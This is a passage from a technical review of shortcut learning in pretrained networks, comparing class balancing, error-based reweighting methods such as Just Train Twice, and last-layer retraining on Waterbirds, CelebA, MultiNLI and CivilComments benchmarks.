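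Changing the proportion of men in the fine-tuning data narrowed the gap in false positive rates between men and women faster than adding more images with the same proportion. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, on 1,024 images, with data in which 80% of the people with eye bags were men. Lowering that share to 70% in the fine-tuning data, but not in the test data, reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.27. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the model ranks people with eye bags above people without them, stayed at 0.88. At 60%, the gap was 0.05 and the AUC fell to 0.85.

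Reweighting existing images had a smaller effect. With weights equivalent to a 60% share, the gap was 0.17. Smaller datasets needed stronger changes, and the effects were less regular on COCO, a more varied collection of everyday scenes. Even so, for each object tested, at least one version of the data reduced the bias while keeping the AUC high.

The theorem from Cohen-Wang and colleagues helps explain when this kind of correction works. Fine-tuning can overwrite a pretrained association between gender and eye bags because its data include men and women both with and without eye bags. It has much less effect on an association when the data contain no relevant examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a study by Salman and colleagues in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network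 trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that inherited biases persisted in that study because the researchers had frozen some layers, but the lack of relevant fine-tuning examples could also be the reason.

Tests designed around one model's weaknesses can easily miss the shortcuts another model inherits from pretraining. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most test sets for shortcuts came from studying networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP is very robust on those tests, but it was trained on different data, which may contain other shortcuts. The paper introduces CounterAnimal, a new set of animal photographs, to look for these. A broadly pretrained model that does well on Waterbirds could therefore still learn a shortcut first on another task, if its pretraining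 has made that shortcut easy to use.

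## Does falling accuracy on minority examples mean that the order has reversed?

If a network learns the shortcut first, its accuracy on minority examples should start low and rise. Just Train Twice depends on that pattern. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported the opposite for BERT on CivilComments. When they fine-tuned the model for ten epochs, its worst-group validation accuracy started high and then fell. Later evidence favours explanations other than a reversed order, in which the pretrained model would have relied first on the wording that makes a comment toxic and only later on the shortcut, the mention of an identity.

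Their follow-up, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), describes the earlier paper as having found a dramatic fall on CelebA too, but the text and caption that accompany the 2023 curves mention only CivilComments. The evidence for a fall on CelebA therefore comes from the 2024 experiments, which ran for about three times as many training steps on that dataset. Neither paper compares these curves with those of a network trained from scratch, so even if the order did reverse, the results could not show that pretraining was the cause.

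### Balancing the classes

LaBonte and colleagues' 2024 explanation involves class balancing. Only 11% of CivilComments training examples are toxic and only 15% of CelebA faces are blond, so researchers often adjust training to give both classes equal weight, which requires no group labels. Subsetting permanently discards random examples of the common class until the classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws half of each batch, on average, from each class. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes, which on average has the same effect as upsampling. The 2023 runs used upsampling.

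The follow-up compared all three balancing methods against no balancing. It used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT-base for CivilComments, with three runs each and no early stopping. (MultiNLI's classes are already balanced.) On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. It did not collapse on Waterbirds.

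Comparing two studies gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost to collapse. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 82.9% accuracy on CelebA's worst group with upsampling and a pretrained ResNet-50, using group labels to choose the training settings and the stopping point. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) got 66.3% with the same kind of network but standard settings and no early stopping. Collapse doesn't explain the whole gap, because Idrissi and colleagues' tuning also raised accuracy without balancing, to 79.7% compared with 44.1% in the 2023 paper.

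LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfits the smallest group in the rare class, such as the blond men in CelebA, because upsampling shows it the same few examples so often. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has examples, each example appears about this many times over their training runs:

| Dataset and epochs | Rare class, upsampled | Common class, upsampled | Either class, no balancing |
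|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 100 epochs | 215 | 65 | 100 |
| CelebA, 20 epochs | 67 | 12 | 20 |
| CivilComments, 20 epochs | 88 | 11 | 20 |

Repetition alone can't explain the collapse, since the model trains on each waterbird image more often than on each blond face or toxic comment, yet accuracy on Waterbirds did not collapse. Class balancing also repeats each image of a blond woman as often as each image of a blond man. If accuracy falls more on blond men, it must be because the model has far fewer different examples of them to learn from.

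### When discarding data helps

Subsetting avoids the extra repetition, but its effect depends on which class contains the small groups. On CelebA, it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. Worst-group accuracy reached 74.1%, the highest of any method the follow-up tried on that dataset. On Waterbirds, subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy. Landbirds are the common class there, so subsetting cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

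LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in a mixture that first discards part of the common class, then upsamples the rare class to match what remains. On CivilComments, the best version kept three non-toxic comments for every toxic one, so each toxic comment appears three times as often as each remaining non-toxic comment, instead of nearly eight times. This gave 77.6% worst-group accuracy, and a two-to-one version gave 81.1% on Waterbirds. Both beat all three standard balancing methods. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse considerably but did not beat subsetting.

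Discarding the data was necessary, because results were worse when the researchers kept the whole dataset and changed only how often they drew from each class. Choosing the method did not require group labels. On all three datasets, picking the method with the highest accuracy on its worse class led to the same choice as using group labels.

### Larger models need suitable balancing

The choice of balancing method also affects whether larger pretrained models are more robust. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, from about 3 million to about 100 million parameters. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models were no better on the worst group and sometimes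 worse, most clearly on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so it could not be used to detect this problem.

They also repeated an earlier study of ResNets, this time with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made increasing model size much more helpful, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. All the models within each family had the same pretraining data, so these results concern model size rather than the breadth of pretraining.

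### What a falling curve can mean

A falling worst-group curve is compatible with at least three changes in the model. The shortcut may be taking over from the core feature, the model may be memorizing its few minority examples, or its threshold for choosing the rare class may be moving. The invented accuracies below show how each could bring CelebA's worst group from 80% down to 45% on held-out photographs:

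| | Blond women | Blond men | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 80% | 85% | 92% |
| Later, if gender takes over | 97% | 45% | 60% | 98% |
| Later, if the model memorizes blond men | 90% | 45% | 85% | 92% |
| Later, if the threshold for "blond" rises | 70% | 45% | 96% | 99% |

If the model comes to rely more on gender than on hair color, accuracy falls for non-blond women as well as blond men, and it rises for the other two groups. Measuring the correlation of the predictions with each feature on group-balanced data after every epoch would show whether this has happened. In the second row of the table, the correlation with gender has risen from about 0.09 to 0.45, while the correlation with hair has fallen from 0.74 to 0.50. The correlation with hair is still slightly higher, so even a worst-group accuracy below 50% doesn't prove that the model relies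 more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

Memorization shows up as a gap between training and held-out accuracy within the same group, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds run. Idrissi and colleagues found such a gap on all four benchmarks. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) found that a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA had a large gap for blond men but not for the majority groups.

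A gap alone doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a network can use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the exceptions. Idrissi and colleagues built a linear example with p = 0.9 and 1,200 noise features. With standard training, the model used the shortcut for majority examples and the noise to memorize minority ones. Weighting the groups equally produced a good classifier, but only if training stopped early enough.

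Removing the neurons responsible for memorization is a more direct test. Nanfack and Belilovsky trained a network in which all images shared some neurons and each training image also had a few extra neurons of its own. Worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with the extra neurons active and about 80% without them. This is strong evidence that memorization can hide a usable core feature, although accuracy with the extra neurons active levelled off at 45% rather than falling from a high start.

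On Waterbirds, memorization seems to explain less. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-50 correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing. Switching off up to three neurons changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on minority groups, but by little more than 2 points on majority groups. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as expected if those neurons stored memorized examples. Still, the network got most of these landbirds wrong even in training, so only about 12 of the 64 points of test error come from failing to generalize from memorized examples.

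### Class weights wear off

A change in the model's decision threshold affects both groups in a class. If the threshold for predicting "blond" rises, accuracy falls for blond women and blond men and rises for everyone else, even if the model's use of hair and gender hasn't changed. The simplest check is to record, after every epoch, the share of held-out examples that the model assigns to each class.

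In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the share of images that a network classified as dogs depended on the weights, but after many epochs there was no clear relationship between the two. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that the effect of the weights faded for cats and dogs.

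Importance weights matter at first because the network can't yet fit every example, so fitting some better means fitting others worse. That trade-off disappears once the network can fit them all. In the linear case without regularization, training then approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal account of the fading effect along these lines. Subsetting has a lasting effect because the discarded examples can no longer influence the boundary.

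If the weights lose their effect during training, that would explain why upsampling and upweighting ended no better than no balancing. It could also explain why accuracy did not fall in the same way on Waterbirds. In the 2023 experiments, LaBonte and colleagues got 72.6% on Waterbirds with class balancing and 72.4% without it, so balancing gave almost no benefit that could fade.

Comparing upsampling with subsetting can't distinguish fading weights from memorization, because subsetting prevents both. A better test is to take the model after the collapse, reset its threshold on held-out data so that it is equally accurate on both classes, and measure worst-group accuracy again. If accuracy recovers, the threshold was the problem. In a related case, *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) reports that classifiers fine-tuned on only some of their classes seem to forget the others, but recognize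 those classes as well as before, and often better, once their output scores are recalibrated.

### What happened on CivilComments and CelebA

On CivilComments, a late shift to the shortcut is the least likely explanation. LaBonte and colleagues identify the worst group as toxic comments that mention an identity. The shortcut predicts the correct label for these comments, so relying on it more should raise accuracy. With balanced classes, the shortcut's p is also only about 60%, so under the two-number model the shortcut would have to be much stronger than the core feature to be learned first. High initial accuracy is therefore unsurprising, with or without pretraining.

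Results from refitting the last layer suggest that the decision threshold explains much of the fall in accuracy. When LaBonte and colleagues refitted the layer on held-out comments without balancing, worst-group accuracy was 57.6%. Balancing the classes raised it to 80.4%, and balancing the groups as well raised it only slightly more, to 81.8%. Most of the lost accuracy could therefore be recovered without correcting for identity. This is not proof, because a refit can change more than the threshold. In a related experiment, refitting on comments that the network had already seen reached only 61.9%, compared with 77.9% when refitting on a held-out part of the training set. This suggests that memorization also plays a part, since a network's features seem more reliable than they are on examples it has memorized.

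The results differ on CelebA, where the same three refits gave 41.9%, 73.7% and 87.0%. Balancing the classes added about 32 points, but correcting for gender added another 13. Gender is also a stronger shortcut, with p at about 71% once the classes are balanced.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments also collapses when upsampling or upweighting balances the groups themselves. In group-balanced batches, gender no longer predicts hair colour, so using it doesn't help the network at first. But once the network has memorized the blond men, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and gender becomes useful again for the remaining examples. Memorization could therefore explain why the network learns the shortcut late. The core feature is still present, since refitting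 the last layer with balanced classes brought a collapsed CelebA model back to about the accuracy of the best class-balanced training.

Even if the models did come to rely mainly on gender late in these runs, worst-group accuracy probably started high because the classes were balanced. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect class balancing to slow the early learning of a shortcut. In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA run, which had no class balancing, worst-group accuracy started low.

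## Can errors still reveal the minority examples when the model is pretrained?

Errors can still reveal minority examples if the pretrained model gets many of them wrong at some point in training. Just Train Twice, the best-known method that relies on such errors, used pretrained identification models in all its original tests. But their training settings kept them from fitting the minority examples, and most related methods weaken the identification model further.

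### Just Train Twice

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an identification model by standard training for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect its error set, meaning every training example that it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this set by standard training.

Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights for Waterbirds and CelebA and a pretrained BERT for MultiNLI and CivilComments. They compared the results with group DRO, which uses the group label of every training example to minimize the loss on the worst group. The last three rows give worst-group accuracy:

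| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs for the identification model | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| λ | 100 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues say that their method closes an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO across four datasets. The share ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

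So pretraining alone doesn't stop the method from working. But a model that starts from ImageNet weights still learns the background before the bird early in fine-tuning, so Waterbirds doesn't test what happens when pretraining reverses the order. The training settings also helped preserve the errors. The identification model trained for 60 epochs, which is long for Waterbirds, but its learning rate was a hundredth of the one chosen for standard training, and the penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong. With less restrictive settings, a ResNet-50 can eventually fit every training image, which would leave the error set empty. The final model did best when the identification model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse when it trained for much less or much more.

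### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues measured how well the error set captures the worst group, which is the group with the lowest test accuracy under standard training. Recall is the share of that group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to that group.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.5% | 94.7% | 67.1% | 96.9% |
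| Precision | 19.1% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Group's share of the training set | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

They also report how over-represented each group is, which lets us reconstruct the Waterbirds error set. It has about 257 images:

| Group | Images in the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 13% |
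| Landbirds on land | 4 | 0.1% |

More than half of these images are majority examples, and the method misses most landbirds on water. The errors partly reflect class imbalance, as waterbirds make up 72% of the error set but only 23% of the training set. The extra waterbirds are still useful, because removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

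Class imbalance has an even larger effect on the other two datasets with a rare class. Blond women, who are majority examples, make up about three-quarters of the CelebA error set. On CivilComments, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention. The identification model therefore classified almost everything as non-toxic, and its errors are simply the toxic class. Repeating these errors six times raises the toxic share of the training set from 11% to a little over 40%, nearly balancing the classes. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. The CivilComments result is therefore weak evidence that errors can reveal the exceptions to a shortcut.

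### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked at errors throughout training instead of at one moment. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right and later wrong, or never gets it right. They collected such examples from MultiNLI with a bag-of-words model, a BiLSTM and BERT-base. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. The BiLSTM is a small recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. Of the three, only BERT-base is a pretrained language model.

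They then fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MultiNLI for three epochs and on one of the forgettable sets for three more. Word overlap in the table is the number of words that the two sentences share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Source of the examples | MultiNLI accuracy of that model | Examples | Overlap in entailments | Overlap in other pairs | BERT's HANS accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
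| Bag of words | 64.0% | 63,390 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 70.5% |
| BiLSTM | 69.6% | 46,740 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 70.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 17,748 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 68.9% |
| Full training set, no second round | – | 392,703 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 62.9% |

In the full training set, entailments have more overlap than other pairs. The two shallow models' sets reverse this pattern, while BERT's set only removes it, so the shallow models seem better at finding minority examples. But BERT's own set still gave a gain of 6.0 points, compared with 7.6 for the bag-of-words set, so the errors of a strong pretrained model were still useful.

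The three sets also differ in size, and a larger set could help simply because it is larger. Two controls suggest that size is not the main explanation. A second round of training on 63,390 random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut the bag-of-words set to the size of BERT's, training on it still worked significantly better than training on BERT's set, although they give no figure.

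BERT's set may also contain more examples that are hard for other reasons. A model fine-tuned only on that set reached 49.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% for one fine-tuned on the same number of random examples. A strong model's remaining errors could include many ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, although the researchers did not check this.

Some of the improvement on HANS came from moving the decision threshold. Before the second round, BERT could already separate entailments from other HANS pairs fairly well, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. Afterwards, the best threshold was the usual 0.5.

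The model that supplies the forgettable examples doesn't have to resemble the model fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning XLNet-large, a stronger pretrained model, on forgettable examples from the bag-of-words model raised its HANS accuracy from 76.1% to 83.1%. But the model that supplies the examples must rely on the shortcut being tested. The bag-of-words examples did not help BERT on a test of whether models rely on the second sentence alone. Raising that score from 76.5% to 78.0% required forgettable examples from a BiLSTM that saw only the second sentence.

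### Deliberately weak identification models

If a strong model learns the core feature too soon to make informative errors, we can use a weaker model to find the minority examples. The weaker model can be one trained on little data or one with few parameters.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limited the training data. They first tested how BERT responds to a planted shortcut by adding a digit to 30% of the MultiNLI training examples. The digit gave the correct label on a share p of those examples and a wrong label on the rest. Early in fine-tuning, accuracy reached 100% on test examples with correct digits and fell towards zero on those with misleading digits. The pattern was clearest at p = 0.9. A digit that encodes the label is an unusually easy shortcut, so this result shows only that pretraining doesn't prevent a shortcut this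 easy from being learned first.

Their identification model is a copy of BERT fine-tuned for several epochs on a small random subset, which for MultiNLI was 2,000 examples. After a single pass over 5,000 examples, most of BERT's predictions had a probability of only about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess among three labels. Three passes over 2,000 examples made it much more confident, which more clearly separates examples that fit the shortcut from those that don't. The model then classifies the rest of the training set, where it can't have memorized the exceptions because it has never seen those examples.

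One version of the method weights each example by 1 − q when training the main model, where q is the probability that the identification model assigned to the correct label. An example with q = 0.98 has almost no effect on training, while one with q = 0.02 keeps nearly its full weight. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.6% without prior knowledge of the shortcut. A version that used prior knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut did only slightly better, at 69.2%.

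Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the model's size instead, using TinyBERT, a pretrained model with 4 million parameters (BERT-base has 110 million). After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, it got 99.8% of the HANS entailments right but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, so pretraining did not stop it from relying almost entirely on word overlap.

The researchers sorted 1,000 of the model's most confident training errors by hand. In 43% of them, the model wrongly predicted contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it wrongly predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. About 86% of these errors were exceptions to one of two known shortcuts.

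Sanh and colleagues used the small model in a product of experts, which adds its scores to those of the main model during training. For two classes, let w be the small model's score for the correct label and m the main model's. The strength of the gradient that the main model receives is

1 − 1/(1 + exp(−(m + w)))

When the main model is undecided (m = 0), the gradient is 0.98 if the small model is confidently wrong (w = −4) and 0.02 if it is confidently right (w = 4). Training therefore concentrates on examples where the shortcut fails. The small model stays frozen, and only the main model makes predictions at test time.

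This raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on HANS entailments from 98.1% to 81.1% and on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. The method discounts majority examples even when they contain useful evidence for the core feature. In an experiment with a planted shortcut, its benefit shrank as p approached 1, because too few counterexamples remained.

These results show that a strong final model does not need a strong identification model. But a small model can reveal only the shortcuts it uses itself, so it could miss one that the larger model learned from its own pretraining.

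### A linear head on frozen features

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) proposed uLA, which restricts the identification model by freezing its features. uLA first trains an encoder on the training images without their labels (self-supervised pretraining). It then fits a linear classifier, or head, to the task labels using the frozen features, and treats the classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the unknown shortcut.

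While training the final model, they adjust its score for each label y by adding

η × log(share of training examples with label y, given the head's prediction)

where η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that there are two classes, η = 1 and the head is right on 95% of training examples. The label that the head predicts then starts with an advantage of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. On majority examples, this already favours the correct label, so the final model has little left to learn. On minority examples, the final model has to overcome the disadvantage by using the core feature. The researchers remove the adjustment at test time.

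Fitting heads for both features showed that the shortcut was much easier to use. The researchers trained the heads on biased data, with p = 99% in the first two datasets, and tested them on group-balanced data:

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images with added textures | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| CelebA | 75.4% | 90.6% |

The core feature may still have been present in the representation despite these figures. The core-feature heads were right at least 94% of the time on biased validation data, which suggests that they were mostly using the shortcut.

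Pretraining on the same biased images probably helps the method. The encoder learns to match altered copies of the same image, and colour and texture are useful for that. It has no labels from which to learn to separate digits from colours. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked that the alterations did not remove the shortcut. A linear head also has too little capacity to memorize all the exceptions, so its errors should last longer than those of a fully fine-tuned network.

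Broad pretraining could remove the first of these advantages by making the core feature easy to use as well. On Waterbirds, the researchers used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights instead of pretraining on the biased images. They tried training the head for 50 to 5,000 steps, and their selection procedure chose 50, which at 64 images per step is less than one pass through the training set. On the other datasets, the chosen heads trained for 10 to 500 epochs. With broader features, the method may have needed early stopping as well as a frozen encoder.

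Worst-group accuracy was still 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group labels. But better features could make the method less effective. Ghosal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen ViT-B/16 features, and it reached 68.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. If it did as well on training images, its errors would include less than a third of that group. Stopping training earlier would help only if the model relied more on the shortcut at first, as in the two-feature example with a more available shortcut. If it relied more on the core feature from the start, even a very short run might produce few useful errors.

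One solution is to make the core feature less available to the model that identifies minority examples. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) removes the class directions from CLIP's image features before fitting a linear classifier. This identified minority groups better and raised worst-group accuracy. The final classifier can still use the full features.

Tests with such broadly pretrained backbones are still not standard. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests a new method with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and a medical dataset, and with small networks trained from scratch on digits. Results like these provide little evidence about which errors a model with much broader pretraining would make.

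### Losses can outlast errors

In the two-feature example with equally strong features, the model never misclassifies a minority example, but at time 1 its loss on minority examples is about 37 times its loss on majority examples. Ranking examples by loss could therefore identify minority examples when collecting errors fails. But a ranking has no natural cutoff, unlike an error set, and difficult or mislabelled majority examples can also have high losses.

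Fazla and Hashemi tested loss-like scores by selecting 10% of the training data and training a new model on it. One score, EL2N, measures the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. Their own method first trains a biased model and, after each epoch, gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which increases the shortcut's lead. It then averages each example's loss over all epochs, so an example that was slow to learn keeps a high score even after its loss has fallen. After selecting high-scoring examples, the method fills the remaining places using a separate score for how difficult the core feature is. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

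| Selected 10% | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Selecting the examples with the highest EL2N scores helped greatly on two datasets but was much worse than random selection on the other two. A high loss therefore does not reliably identify minority examples, or at least is not enough for choosing a training set. Fazla and Hashemi argue that a single score mixes the difficulty of the core feature with that of the shortcut, so they measure the two separately.

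Another approach is to look for training images on which a converged model's predictions are sensitive to perturbation. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports flagging 462 such images in Waterbirds. Of these, 169 were minority examples, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. The method found about 70% of each minority group, whereas the error set from Just Train Twice contained 88% of the waterbirds on land but only 37% of the landbirds on water.

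Memorization could explain this fragility. When Nanfack and Belilovsky removed neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, they needed to remove fewer to change its predictions for blond men than for other people. But if a pretrained model classifies minority examples using the core feature, fitting them requires less memorization, and this signal could weaken as well.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

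Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for the training set, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to choose settings such as the stopping time and λ. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small labelled validation set can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many images.

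uLA avoids this requirement by using the head's predictions in place of group labels. It divides the validation set by true label and predicted label, then chooses the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst of these parts, or in some experiments the highest average across them. This works only if the head's errors follow the shortcut, so a head that learned the core feature would undermine both the training and the choice of settings.

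Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested Just Train Twice with a shortcut that agreed with the label on 87.5% of training examples. They measured AUC on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label:

| Dataset and starting weights | Standard training | Just Train Twice, no group labels | Just Train Twice, groups defined by label and shortcut |
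|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, random weights | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Chest X-rays, ImageNet weights | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.791 |
| CelebA, ImageNet weights | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| CivilComments, pretrained BERT | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.831 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the researchers used group labels to choose the settings. Without group labels, the method clearly beat standard training only on the digits, which was also the only dataset where the network wasn't pretrained. We would expect this if pretraining made errors less informative, but the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, and Alloula and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of the digit task. Choosing settings with suitable group labels also improved the X-ray and CivilComments results, so the pretrained models' errors could still be useful there, but choosing by average accuracy didn't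 find those settings.

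## Does last-layer retraining depend on which feature was learned first?

Most of the evidence suggests that last-layer retraining does not depend on which feature was learned first. The method only requires that the core feature be decodable at the end of training, so the order matters only if learning the shortcut first keeps the core feature from developing. This is less of a concern with pretrained networks, because the core feature is often decodable before fine-tuning begins. However, fine-tuning on noisy labels can make it harder to decode.

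### Deep Feature Reweighting

The best-known version of last-layer retraining has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a network on the whole training set by standard training, ignoring groups.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze everything else.
3. Build a group-balanced set by keeping every validation example from the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
4. Compute the frozen features of these examples and fit a logistic regression to them, which becomes the new last layer.

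Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps with ten random samples and average the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, the balanced set has only 133 images per group, far fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so they add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They tune only the strength of this penalty.

The method needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set. Group DRO needs them for both. The figures are worst-group accuracies, with CivilComments divided into 16 overlapping groups:

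| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

### Does the shortcut crowd out the core feature?

To find out what a network knows about birds when it relies on backgrounds, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different values of p. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey:

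| Fine-tuning images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| p = 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| p = 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| p = 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

At p = 100%, the network was trained on no minority examples, yet it recognized birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. All these networks started from ImageNet weights, so much of this ability may have come from pretraining. The last row also shows that backgrounds can disrupt a network's predictions even when they were never a shortcut in its fine-tuning data.

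Networks trained from scratch are a better test of whether learning the shortcut first does lasting damage. When an easy digit was stacked above a harder picture, Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the picture at p = 95% or 99% almost as accurately as from a network trained on the lower pictures alone. At p = 100%, this was not true for the hardest pictures, cars and trucks.

We would expect that failure from the slowdown factor 4p(1 − p). At p = 100% the factor is zero, so once the network has fitted the shortcut, there is no training signal left for learning the core feature. At 99% the factor is only 0.04, but that was enough for the core feature to develop over a full training run. Learning the shortcut first can therefore make last-layer retraining fail, but in these experiments it did so only when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature and the data contained no exceptions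 to the shortcut.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* compares standard training of pretrained networks with group DRO, which discourages reliance on the shortcut throughout fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for standard training, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On all six datasets in the study, the robust training methods gained at most one or two points over standard training once both had a retrained last layer. Their main benefit was therefore a better last layer, since the features beneath it were about equally good.

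Training length also had little effect on accuracy after refitting. On some datasets, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, but refitting the last checkpoint recovered it about as well as refitting an earlier one. Reducing reliance on the shortcut didn't necessarily improve the features. Training on CelebA without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it.

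### Features that were never fine-tuned

If pretraining has made the core feature decodable, the order in which fine-tuning learns the features may hardly matter. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tests this by training the last layer on group-balanced data before any fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k (also known as ImageNet-21k) reached 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after.

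ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so this second network had probably learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning. The paper therefore warns against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features. A high Waterbirds score after last-layer retraining is also weak evidence that the network learned the core feature during fine-tuning despite the shortcut, because it may have already learned that feature in pretraining.

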